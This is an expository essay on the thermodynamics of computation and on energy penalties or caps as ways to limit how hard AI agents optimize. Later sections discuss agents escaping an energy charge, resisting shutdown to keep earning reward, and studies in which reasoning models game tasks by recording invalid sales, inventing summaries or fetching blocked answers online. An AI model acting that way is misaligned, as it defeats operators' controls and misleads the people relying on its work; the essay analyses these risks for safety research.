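Suppose a wall is equally likely to be present or absent and has a 10% chance of changing by the next step, and a robot's memory perfectly matches its current state. The memory holds 1 bit of information about the current state and 0.53 bits about the next, so the waste is 0.47 bits, the same as under Hanson's rule.

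*Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (Thompson, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to agents that must respond to each input before seeing the next. In its example, Bob repeatedly asks Alice one of two yes-or-no questions, chosen at random. If he asks the same question twice in a row, her answers must agree. Otherwise, her second answer must be random. Alice therefore has to remember the last question and her answer, which takes 2 bits. Half the time the next question is different and her memory doesn't help, so those 2 bits contain only 0.5 bits of information about the next exchange, and she wastes at least 1.5 kT ln 2 of energy per question.

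This waste comes from having to answer immediately. If Alice could wait for a long list of questions and answer them together, she could in principle avoid almost all of it. A quantum memory would also reduce the waste, to 0.5 kT ln 2, because it could represent Alice's four possible situations as partly overlapping states of a single quantum bit. Two agents that behave identically can therefore need different minimum amounts of energy because they store their memories differently.

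### Energy from a predictable world

An agent can also gain energy from what it knows, as Maxwell's demon does before it has to clear its memory. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, calculated how much. In their model, the environment hands the agent a symbol, the agent replaces it with another, and the environment uses that to produce the next one. The agent gains work when it takes a symbol it could predict and lets it become random. Its average gain, in units of kT ln 2 per round, is at most

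H(action given memory) − H(observation given memory),

where H is entropy in bits. The largest gain that any agent could achieve is the environment's "work capacity".

Suppose the environment ignores the agent and produces 0s and 1s, where a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is followed by either with equal probability. About a third of the symbols are 1s, so a third of the time an agent with a memory knows what comes next. It can gain up to a third of kT ln 2 per round, while an agent without a memory can gain only 0.08 kT ln 2.

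Prediction is less useful when the agent's actions affect what it sees. In one example, the environment always returns a 0 after the agent sends a 0, but returns a random symbol after a 1. The best agent sends 0 about 71% of the time and forgets what it sent, which gains 0.27 kT ln 2 of energy per round. An agent that remembered its actions could predict the environment better, but it would gain nothing, because its actions would have no entropy given its memory. Fiderer and colleagues conclude that an efficient agent sometimes has to forget information that would help it predict.

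The amounts of energy are tiny. At a third of kT ln 2 per round, an agent at room temperature would need about 10^21 rounds per second to gain one watt. In principle, though, an operator who rations an agent's energy also has to count predictable data as an energy source.

### Bits per joule

If the energy an agent must use depends on how much information it handles, it seems natural to rate agents by the information they handle per joule. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two such measures, one for learning and one for control.

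The measure for learning is "thermodynamic epiplexity per joule", which is the information about the environment's structure that an agent adds to its memory, divided by the energy used. An agent that uses 5 joules to discover which of 1,024 equally likely mazes it is in scores 2 bits per joule. The measure for control is "empowerment per joule". Empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes. A robot that can reliably bring about any of 16 distinguishable results has 4 bits of empowerment, whichever one it chooses.

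In Takahashi and Hayashi's derivation, an agent that keeps reusing the same memory can learn at most one bit for each kT ln 2 of heat it releases, which is also the limit for erasure. The limit disappears if the agent receives blank memory from outside and nobody counts the energy needed to prepare it, because the agent can copy information into blank memory reversibly, releasing arbitrarily little heat. A measure of the agent's energy use therefore has to include the energy needed to prepare the blank memory it receives.

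They also calculate how many bits language models save per joule of extra training energy. Pythia is a family of models trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens. From published test results, they calculate that the version with 410 million parameters needs 3.44 bits to encode each token of a test text, and the version with a billion parameters needs 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so it saves about 0.1 bits per extra joule. This result depends heavily on their choice of a billion tokens. With a trillion, it would be about 100 bits per joule.

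Neither measure counts deliberation. If an agent spends a year thinking about data it already has, it learns nothing new about its environment in this sense, so the extra energy only lowers its score. Empowerment describes what an agent's body and surroundings allow it to do, not how it decides what to do. Researchers have not settled on a common unit. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) lists several other recent proposals, including one that rates intelligence by the watts it requires and another that combines entropy with the length of a computation.

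### A price on departing from a default

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun put a price on the choice itself. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, published in a journal the following year, describe a decision as a change from one set of probabilities to another. Before deliberating, an agent would pick each option x with a default probability p₀(x). Afterwards it picks x with probability p(x). The agent chooses p to maximize

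Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)].

U(x) is the utility of option x, so the first sum is the expected utility. The second sum is the divergence of the choice probabilities from the default, measured as information. It is zero if deliberation leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the agent favours options that it was unlikely to pick by default. The parameter β determines how much expected utility must increase to justify each unit of information, and a higher β means a smaller increase is enough.

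The best choice of p is proportional to p₀(x)e^(βU(x)). Suppose a robot at a junction can go left (utility 1) or right (utility 0), and by default it would toss a coin. With β = 0, it still tosses the coin. With β = 1, it goes left 73% of the time, a divergence of 0.16 bits. With β = 5, it goes left 99.3% of the time, a divergence of 0.94 bits. As β grows without limit, the probability of going left approaches 1 and the divergence approaches one bit.

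The logarithm follows from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities: the cost depends only on probabilities, less probable results cost more, and the costs of successive steps add up. For example, narrowing 1,048,576 equally likely options to 1,024 costs 10 bits, and narrowing those to one costs another 10. The total is 20 bits, the same as narrowing the original set to one option in a single step.

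Ortega and Braun introduce the theory with the one-particle cylinder, but the cost in their formula is a general measure of effort, such as dollars or time, rather than heat. They also note that fixing one bit takes different amounts of energy in different devices, such as a molecule in a box, a coin, a door or a train. Closing a door may take one joule to fix a single bit, which is 3.5 × 10^20 times the Landauer limit. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains that the "energy" in this kind of formula stands for how good the options are, and the entropy term stands for the processing needed to choose. β has the mathematical role of an inverse temperature, but cooling an agent's processor would not change it.

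### Picking one option in a million

The energy assigned to a choice in this way can differ greatly from the work of deliberating. For example, an agent may have 1,048,576 options, all equally likely by default, of which exactly one is good. Choosing the good option with certainty is a divergence of 20 bits from the default, which corresponds to about 6 × 10^-20 joules at the Landauer limit and room temperature.

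An agent that searches for the option by drawing at random and testing each draw needs about a million tests on average, or half that if it never repeats an option. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (2015) gives a general rule for agents that sample from their default and accept or reject each option. A divergence of D bits from the default takes at least 2^D samples on average. Each further bit therefore doubles the minimum search, while adding only a fixed amount to the energy equivalent of the divergence. If each test erases 1,000 random bits, a million tests release at least 3 × 10^-12 joules, about fifty million times the energy equivalent of the 20 bits.

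The number of tests depends on how the agent searches. If each question can rule out half of the remaining options, 20 questions are enough to find one option in a million. The divergence measures how selective the final choice is, not how long the search took. If an agent tests a million alternatives and then does what it would have done by default, the divergence is zero.

Defenders of the theory can answer that β represents the search. Ortega and Braun imagine an agent that draws options at random and keeps the best one so far until its resources run out. In their example, the options are worth between 1 and 10, each draw lowers the payoff by 0.02, and the agent does best to stop after about 35 draws. They prove that for large numbers of draws, the result comes close to their formula with the number of draws in place of β. This gives the theory only limited support, because with enough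 draws both procedures almost always pick the best option.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, simulated an agent choosing among a million options with utilities between 0 and 1. The agent inspected options in random order and accepted each with a probability that rose with its utility. A parameter like β controlled how choosy it was. The number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to this parameter and did not depend on the total number available, as long as the mix of utilities stayed the same. Under this acceptance rule, the agent needs to inspect about 200 options to reach an average utility of 0.99, and about 2,000 to reach 0.999. The tenfold increase in search adds only about 3.3 bits to the divergence. The number of options inspected is therefore a better measure than the divergence for limiting deliberation.

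In the other answer, which comes from reversible computing, search and selection do differ. The agent can uncompute each test before starting the next. If it is looking for the best option, it also has to replace its record of the best so far, which happens about 13 times on average for a million options in random order. It can store the old records and uncompute them at the end. A million tests then have no minimum energy requirement, and only the 20-bit choice remains. The agent can clear even that from its memory if it still has the data that determined the choice, but it would have to repeat the search in reverse.

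This answer holds for the least energy a decision could require, but long deliberation can raise that minimum indirectly by giving the world more time to change. Suppose the search relies on 1,000 one-bit observations, and each observed bit has a 10% chance of changing before the agent can undo the observation. Clearing the records then releases at least 1.3 × 10^-18 joules, over twenty times the minimum for the choice itself. A faster agent could make a billion tests in the same time without raising that minimum.

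## Charging an agent for energy so that it deliberates less

An energy penalty would work even if there were no physical minimum on the energy needed for thinking, because the designer sets the penalty. The designer subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's score for every joule it uses. An agent that tries to maximize its score will then stop thinking once further thought is unlikely to add more to the score than the penalty would subtract.

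The proposals are mostly informal. The commenter in *Laziness in AI* suggests measuring planning in joules and also counting the joules it would take to reach each goal. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum essay online by September 2015, proposes penalizing computing power instead. Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* makes the most careful case. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip, so a goal about the world can also be a goal about the agent's own thinking. Kinniment notes that thinking harder already uses up animals' resources, and that people often settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one.

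### Stopping at a good enough ticket

Kinniment illustrates the idea with a slot machine that prints tickets for a fee. Each ticket shows a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player can buy as many as they like but can cash in only the best one. If tickets are free, the player should keep drawing tickets until they get a 1.

Suppose the best ticket so far is worth x. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − x, and when it does, it is better by (1 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore (1 − x)²/2. If a draw costs c, the player should stop once this gain is no larger than c, which happens when

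x ≥ 1 − √(2c).

Planning several draws ahead doesn't change the answer. The best ticket never loses value, so later draws can't be worth more than the next one.

With c = 0.02, the player stops at the first ticket worth 0.8 or more. One ticket in five is that good, so the player draws five tickets on average.

| Cost per draw | Stops at | Average draws | Average value of best ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
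| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |

Each ticket stands for a plan the agent could evaluate, and c is the energy needed to evaluate it multiplied by the penalty per joule. If evaluating a plan takes 100 joules and the designer deducts 0.0002 points per joule, c is 0.02. The number of plans the agent evaluates varies with the inverse square root of the penalty, so the designer has to quadruple the penalty to halve that number.

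This agent accepts the first good enough plan, but it is still a maximizer, because stopping early maximizes its score after the energy charge. Kinniment suggests that it might therefore have no reason to rewrite itself to search harder, whereas an agent with a built-in threshold might. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar rule for groups of agents, in which each agent stops planning when the marginal gain no longer exceeds the marginal cost.

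The charge would also stop Arbital's maximizer from making more and more pink cars to be surer that one of them is pink. If success is worth one point, raising its probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worth 0.0009 points. At a charge of 0.0002 points per joule, the agent would use at most 4.5 joules on that improvement, which is far too little to make another car.

The ticket machine example makes the penalty look more effective than it often would be, however, because no ticket can be worth more than 1. Suppose instead that ticket values have no maximum, and the chance of drawing one worth more than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. If the player's best ticket so far is worth x, the expected gain from another draw is 1/x. With the same cost of 0.02 per draw, the player keeps going until they have a ticket worth at least 50, which takes 2,500 draws on average instead of five. A penalty therefore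 restrains an agent least when a few extreme plans would score far higher than the rest. Those are the plans that worry safety researchers most, so the designer also has to cap the score.

### Paying for the plan as well as the planning

A charge on all energy also covers carrying out the plan, so it affects which plan the agent prefers. Suppose one plan would score 0.9 and take 1,000 joules to carry out, and another would score 0.75 and take 10 joules. At 0.0002 points per joule, the first is worth 0.7 after the charge and the second 0.748, so the agent picks the second. It would do this even if it had already finished deliberating about both plans.

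Kinniment regards this as a practical problem, because an energy charge high enough to make the agent search less might also make it reject the plans its users want. One remedy is to build systems in which every plan takes little computation to carry out, or about the same amount. Simpler plans would still have an advantage, because they take less computation to think about.

The commenter in *Laziness in AI* thinks charging an AI for the energy it uses to carry out its actions would be useful in itself. An AI that wants to see people smile could speak kindly to them or wire up their facial muscles, and speaking kindly takes much less energy. But an action's energy use is a poor guide to its harm. An agent with 100 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^8 joules, could write hundreds of millions of tokens at about a joule each. A few of those tokens might persuade someone to do something disastrous,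 or set up another machine to do the work.

The designer could try to cover such cases by charging for all the extra energy that anyone uses because of the agent's actions. A large enough charge would give the agent a reason to reduce energy use everywhere, and in the extreme case to put out the stars. To prevent this, the designer could give no credit for reducing energy use below what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The designer would then have to define "doing nothing" and work out what would have followed from it. The agent could also offset its own energy use by preventing other energy use that would have happened anyway, and many plans change the world drastically without using much extra energy.

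### When the agent gives up

If the price is high enough, the agent does best by doing nothing. In the ticket example, a player who has no ticket shouldn't buy one for more than 0.5, because a ticket is worth 0.5 on average.

Kinniment describes an agent that earns a reward for each puzzle it solves, and each puzzle is harder than the last. Suppose each is worth one point, and the first takes 1,000 joules to solve, the second 2,000, and so on. If the agent is charged 0.0002 points per joule, the charge is less than the reward for the first four puzzles, equal to it for the fifth, and 1.2 points for the sixth. The agent stops after four or five. If it is also charged for the energy it uses while idle, it then does best to switch itself off.

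Safety researchers worry that AIs will resist being shut down, so an agent that switches itself off when it finishes its task would be welcome. But it will do so only if it has nothing left to gain or protect. An agent whose job is to keep a street lit for five years earns points while the lamps work, so it has a reason to stay on and to stop anyone from turning it off. An agent charged for energy may also give up before doing anything useful, if it realizes that the puzzles are too hard or the energy charge is too high.

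*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* tries to avoid this by applying the penalty only if the agent succeeds. The essay's example is a request for a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips. A separate AI predicts how likely each plan is to work, and the planner's goal is to reach a plan with a 90% chance of success in as little time as possible. The planner gains nothing by giving up or by raising the chance to 99.99%. The task must also have a pass mark, so the request can't be for as many paperclips as possible.

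Critics asked why the plan that takes the least thought should be the safest. The essay's author replied that a less powerful intelligence could have come up with the same plan, and that we don't worry about people of ordinary intelligence taking over the world. This is a reason to expect less ingenious plans, but a crude plan can also do a lot of damage. The author also worried that the planner's quickest answer might be a copy of its own code with the time limit removed. In the essay, the predicting AI has unlimited resources, so the scheme limits the planner's thinking but not the total computation.

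### A price or a cap

An energy cap limits the agent even if it doesn't care about energy, which is an advantage because nobody knows how to give an AI a goal reliably. But a cap gives the agent no reason to stop early. If it can evaluate 500 plans before the power runs out, it will evaluate all 500, even if the fifth was good enough. The agent also has a reason to look for more energy.

Better hardware also affects the two differently. The table shows the effect in the ticket example if the energy needed to evaluate a plan falls from 100 joules to 1 joule.

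| | 100 joules per plan | 1 joule per plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty of 0.0002 points per joule | 5 plans on average, 500 joules | 50 plans on average, 50 joules |
| Cap of 500 joules | 5 plans | 500 plans |

A hundredfold improvement in the hardware's energy efficiency allows the agent to think a hundred times as much under the cap. The agent thinks only ten times as much under the penalty, and its energy use falls by nine-tenths. A penalty therefore limits thinking better than a cap as hardware improves, but an operator who watched only energy use would wrongly conclude that the agent was thinking less.

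Caps limit deliberation more reliably when the stakes rise. If every ticket becomes worth 100 times as much and the energy penalty stays the same, the penalized agent again evaluates 50 plans instead of five, but the capped agent evaluates no more than before. An operator could use a penalty to make the agent stop early on ordinary tasks and a cap to limit its deliberation if it decides that a task deserves much more.

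A limit can also be part of the agent's goal. *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* applies one to Yudkowsky's puzzle of how to get a powerful AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without doing anything disruptive. The AI would have to keep the predicted entropy production of the surrounding region within a set margin of what it would be if the AI did nothing. The author conjectures that useful work needs much less entropy production than a catastrophe does. One objection in the replies is that small actions can have large and unpredictable effects, so nobody could calculate the comparison exactly. The author thinks a reasonable approximation would be enough.

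The same post suggests monitoring the agent's own entropy production and argues that this would limit the number of search steps on any hardware. It concedes that this limit is many orders of magnitude above what today's computers could reach. The limit also would not hold for an agent that uncomputed its rejected plans.

### A penalty that weakens the search for its own flaws

Nobody expects to write a perfect energy penalty. A clever agent would probably find a way around it, for example by moving its thinking to a machine that the penalty doesn't cover. Kinniment's most original suggestion is that even a flawed penalty might partly deter the agent from looking for a way around it, because the agent would be penalized for the thinking this takes.

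Suppose one plan in 1,000 is an escape plan, which frees the agent from the energy charge and so scores extremely well. An agent that examines 10,000 plans before acting is almost certain to find one, while an agent that stops at the first good enough plan, after about five, has only about a 0.5% chance. The charge is already in force when the agent takes its first action, so it protects against escape even at that point. An ordinary rule against one kind of plan doesn't protect in this way, because it does nothing to reduce the effort the agent puts into finding loopholes in it.

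But the agent acts many times, and after a single escape it is no longer charged for thinking and goes back to searching for the best possible plan. If the chance of escape is 1% per step, the chance of at least one escape in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Even at 0.5% per step it is 39%. To keep the chance over 100 steps below 1%, the chance per step has to be under about 0.01%. If the agent examines five plans at a time, fewer than one plan in 50,000 can be an escape. A commenter in *Laziness in AI* raises a similar problem with agents that choose somewhat at random. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being the next step in building a bomb, and the bomb takes ten steps, the agent will finish it after about 10,000 actions on average.

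Kinniment acknowledges that the protection does not last, and concludes that it would need a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps or some additional safeguard. A partial escape makes a further escape more likely, because an agent that finds a way to halve the rate it is charged for energy examines about seven plans per step instead of five. The agent's behaviour could therefore change suddenly from mild to extreme after a small change in that rate or in the rewards.

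The argument also assumes that the agent comes across plans at random. A trained agent may think of some kinds of plan first, and if avoiding the charge is one of them, making the agent think less won't help. The self-protection argument seems sound for short tasks in which ways to avoid the charge are rare and hard to think of, but it is much weaker for an agent that runs for months.

### Training models with a price on computation

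Developers already penalize AI models for thinking, mainly to save money. They usually do this during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. Kinniment points to an early example by Alex Graves, a neural network that decides at each step whether to keep computing and incurs a penalty for the time it takes.

Training usually penalizes language models for the number of tokens they generate. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes many variants. One system, Autothink, gives higher rewards to correct answers when they are short and to wrong answers when they are long, so the model learns to keep trying when it is stuck. Another adjusts the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) uses the simplest penalty, cutting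 off answers that run too long. It found that the accuracy lost under this penalty came from poor training methods rather than the penalty's simplicity.

Counting tokens also makes it possible to charge for deliberation separately from execution, which metering electricity can't do. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) slightly reduces the reward for a correct answer with each reasoning token but doesn't count the tokens of the final answer. If each reasoning token multiplied the reward by 0.9999, for example, a model would keep 90% of the reward after 1,000 tokens and 37% after 10,000.

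Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose a similar charge for agents that act over many steps. At each step the agent either writes a new plan or keeps the old one, and the training objective penalizes only the tokens in new plans. They also tested how often agents should plan, using a language model with no extra training in a maze-like puzzle and a survival game. Agents that planned every few steps did better than agents that planned before every action or never planned. Agents that replan too often keep changing direction. A charge on planning could therefore make some agents better at reaching their goals, which their users would welcome, but this is different from mild optimization.

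Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of an agent giving up in *CARE-PO*, where they penalised models for using tools such as web search. When they trained a model with 27 billion parameters using a conventional reward for efficiency, it drifted towards making no tool calls. Their own method first estimates how many calls each task needs. A correct answer earns between 0.5 and 1.5 points, with fewer points the more calls the model makes relative to the estimate. A wrong answer always earns less than a correct one, however few calls the model made. The method also penalises the model for evidence it should have found but didn't, so making no calls is penalised as much as using the whole estimate.

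All three models trained this way kept using tools. Each has a low-effort and a high-effort setting. On GAIA, a test of long tasks that require tools, five of the six combinations of model and setting solved more tasks than the original model with fewer tool calls, and the sixth solved as many with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other sets of questions, the low-effort setting made between a quarter and a half as many calls as the original. The smallest and largest models did at least as well as before, but the middle one became less accurate.

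Much of this saving came from cutting unnecessary calls. Ye and colleagues had examined 221 runs by untrained models and judged 68% of the calls unnecessary. Once those calls are gone, further savings reduce accuracy. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), halving the target for spending on tools from 8 to 4 lowered accuracy by 3.14 percentage points, while raising it above 8 helped only a little.

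Few experiments have penalized energy use directly. Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, trained a small model to decide which of nine language models should answer each question. They first gave about 3,000 questions to all nine and recorded the energy the graphics processor used above its idle level. A correct answer earned 2 points minus a penalty, and a wrong one lost a point. The penalty depended on how the chosen model's energy use ranked among the nine, so the penalty for a model using 3,800 joules might be only slightly larger than for one using 280.

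The trained router answered 60.9% of the test questions correctly, using an average of 1,692 joules per answer. An existing router, UniRoute, got 61.8% right with 2,192 joules, so the trained router used 23% less energy but was slightly less accurate. These figures leave out the energy the router itself used. Sending every question to one medium-sized model gave higher accuracy, 64.0%, and used only 282 joules per answer, although that model did badly on one of the seven tests. With a different penalty setting, the trained router sent every question to the same model. It used only 297 joules per answer, but its accuracy on competition mathematics was 36.9%, half that of the main version.

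In all these experiments, the penalty for using tokens applies only during training, so a trained model's brevity is a learned habit. Unlike the player with the tickets, the model may not weigh the benefit of more thinking against the tokens it would use, and the habit may not hold on an unfamiliar task.

### Is shorter reasoning milder?

None of these training experiments tested whether the models came to choose less extreme plans. They measured computation and accuracy, and a model can reach the same extreme plan in fewer words. The closest evidence comes from studies that vary how much a model reasons and check for specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

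*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at different reasoning settings. In one set of programming tasks where the project's history contained the correct fix, GPT-5.6-sol looked it up in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and blocked most of the internet, the model still tried to find the answer online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort. This model took far fewer shortcuts when it reasoned less, which is consistent with the case for a penalty.

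Turning reasoning off altogether, however, raised the total cost to 4.58 times that of low effort on tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, and the average number of calls to the model rose from 5.4 to 21.5. A charge on reasoning tokens alone might therefore lead an agent to replace thought with trial and error, which could use more energy and affect the world more.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested a wider range of behaviour. In one of their eight settings, a model that is short of its sales quota can reach it only by recording invalid sales. In another, a model can invent a summary of a missing article. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed the tasks more often at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also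 gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. Two Claude models gamed the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as at any other reasoning level, which suggests that models can find some exploits without deliberating.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning had a clearer effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after this training and found that it raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%. Penalizing such a model for thinking longer would not remove the tendency to game that it learned in training.

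## How far hardware is from the physical minimum

An energy cap restricts an agent less and less as hardware improves, so an operator needs to know how much further hardware can improve. Today's chips use thousands of times more energy per switch than the Landauer limit, so that limit doesn't yet constrain them. Conventional chips will probably reach other limits first, set by the need for reliable switches and by the wires that connect them. Reversible chips might avoid these limits, but so far their makers have shown only simple test chips.

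### Where a chip's energy goes

Nearly all processors use CMOS technology, in which each transistor has a gate that can hold a small electric charge. A charged gate stands for 1 and an empty gate for 0. If a gate has capacitance C, the charge it holds per volt, charging it to a voltage V draws CV² of energy from the supply. Half of this energy becomes heat while the gate charges, and the other half becomes heat when it discharges.

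*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) calculates that CV² is 30 to 50 attojoules for a state-of-the-art transistor, or 10,000 to 17,000 times the Landauer limit. An attojoule is 10^-18 joules. Most chip operations use much more energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures, shown here in femtojoules (10^-15 joules) and as multiples of the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin.

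| What the chip does | Femtojoules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks current through one transistor for 100 picoseconds, about the time a switch takes | 0.001 | 350 |
| Switches a logic gate | 0.1 to 100 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Stores a bit in main memory | 10 | 3.5 million |
| Does one 16-bit arithmetic operation | 150 | 52 million |
| Sends a bit across the chip | 600 | 210 million |
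| Reads a bit from main memory | 5,000 | 1.7 billion |
| Sends a bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

Moving a bit takes so much energy because wires, like transistors, hold charge. Their capacitance is about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022 while transistors kept shrinking. At 0.7 volts, charging a one-millimetre wire takes about 100 femtojoules, over 2,000 times as much as switching the transistor that Mamaluy and colleagues analysed. Ho and colleagues think wires probably now use more of a chip's energy than transistors do.

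Leakage is current that flows through transistors even when they are off. The amount in the table is tiny, but every transistor leaks all the time. NVIDIA's H100, an AI processor, has 80 billion transistors. If each one leaked 6.5 billionths of a watt, as some older designs do, the chip would waste about 520 of its 700 watts. With newer transistor designs, the same number of transistors could waste as little as 0.01 watts.

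For a language model, memory access has the largest effect on energy use. Reading one 16-bit parameter from main memory takes about 80 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules), while multiplying by it and adding the result to a running total takes about 0.3 picojoules. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so the chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. This means the energy needed to generate an agent's token depends partly on how many other users share the machine.

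### Why a reliable switch needs about 100 kT

A switch whose energy was cut to the Landauer limit would be useless for ordinary logic, because thermal motion would make its state effectively random. The chance that thermal motion pushes a switch over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when E is the Landauer limit of kT ln 2.

The H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If each transistor has one chance to go wrong in each cycle, the chip has about 1.5 × 10^20 chances for error per second. A barrier of 40 kT would allow about 600 errors per second, while a 64 kT barrier would allow about one per year. Designers also need a margin for imperfect parts. For logic that must give the same answer every time, Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules. Today's best transistors use about 75 to 120 times that.

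This minimum applies to the energy of the signal. The erasure experiment by Jun and colleagues showed that a chip doesn't have to turn all of that energy into heat. Ordinary CMOS turns all of it into heat because it drains each gate abruptly. Some computations can also tolerate errors. Mamaluy and colleagues expect that neural networks could run on switches below 100 kT, since an occasional wrong bit among billions of multiplications rarely changes the answer.

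### Why published gaps differ a trillionfold

Published estimates of how far AI is from the physical minimum differ by more than ten orders of magnitude. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, put the gap at about 5 × 10^19. Tkachenko's figures imply a gap of about 10^8 for running a large language model and about 10^7 for training one. The two estimates for running a model assume similar energy use.

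Litowitz and colleagues count only the information in the output. A model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 produces at most 16.6 bits per token, and the predictability of English reduces this to between 3 and 5. They settle on 12 bits as a working figure. Erasing 12 bits at the Landauer limit takes

12 × 2.87 × 10^-21 = 3.4 × 10^-20 joules.

They estimate that a current model uses 1.8 joules per token, and dividing one by the other gives 5 × 10^19.

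Tkachenko counts the arithmetic. A model with 65 billion parameters does about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.3 × 10^11 operations. If each one discards 16 bits, the minimum is

1.3 × 10^11 × 16 × 2.87 × 10^-21 = 6 × 10^-9 joules.

Against an actual use of roughly one joule, the gap is 1.7 × 10^8.

The two estimates disagree almost entirely because they count different things, as swapping their methods shows. Litowitz and colleagues assume about 10^12 operations per token. If each operation erases 16 bits, their minimum rises to 4.6 × 10^-8 joules per token and their gap falls to 4 × 10^7. Counting 12 bits per token instead raises Tkachenko's gap to 3 × 10^19.

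Other choices are just as defensible. Ho and colleagues suggest that a 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800 transistors, and that perhaps a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at any moment, or about 480 switches per operation. One could count each switch as an erasure, or require 100 kT per switch so that the chip is reliable. The table gives the result of each method for a 65-billion-parameter model that uses one joule per token, along with Tkachenko's estimate for an ideal network of springs.

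| What counts as the computation | Minimum per token (joules) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producing 12 bits of output | 3.4 × 10^-20 | 3 × 10^19 |
| Moving the parts of a spring network at full speed | 10^-14 | 10^14 |
| Erasing 16 bits per operation | 6 × 10^-9 | 1.7 × 10^8 |
| Erasing 480 bits per operation | 1.8 × 10^-7 | 6 × 10^6 |
| Switching 480 transistors reliably per operation | 2.6 × 10^-5 | 4 × 10^4 |

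The minimum energy for generating a token depends on the kind of machine that generates it, so none of these figures is the minimum for every machine. Counting only the output suits an ideal reversible computer, which would uncompute all its arithmetic and have nothing else to erase. Counting 16 bits per operation suits a machine that discards its intermediate results. The last row comes closest to the chips that companies sell, and it leaves the smallest gap between current hardware and the minimum. An operator who wants to know how much more computation a joule could support should start from that row, then consider how likely anyone is to build the other machines.

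### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues tried to work out how efficient CMOS could ever become. They considered four-bit arithmetic, because neural networks can often manage with such rough numbers, and added up two amounts of energy for each operation:

(energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre of wire × length of a wire × number of wires × V²).

They gave each quantity a range. A simple circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch at a time, but control circuits could raise the number of switches to as many as 3,000. They allowed 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, or about 7 to 240 kT. The voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but its on and off states would be barely distinguishable, and correcting the errors would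 probably use up the energy saved. They ignored leakage, which they expect to stay small.

With values from the middle of each range, 300 switches use about 5 × 10^-17 joules, and charging 300 wires uses about the same amount. Better transistors alone would therefore at most double the efficiency of such a chip. Ho and colleagues then drew random values from all the ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation. Even at this limit, one operation would use 74,000 times the energy needed to erase one bit.

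To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits. The ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic is then a sixteenth as high, at 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 at its peak, so chips could improve by a factor of 207. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

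The estimate probably overstates how efficient future chips will be, because it assumes that the short wires inside an arithmetic unit are typical, whereas running a real model also requires fetching its parameters over much longer ones. It also excludes reversible, analogue and optical machines, so it is an upper limit for one technology rather than for computing in general.

### How much room is left in 2026

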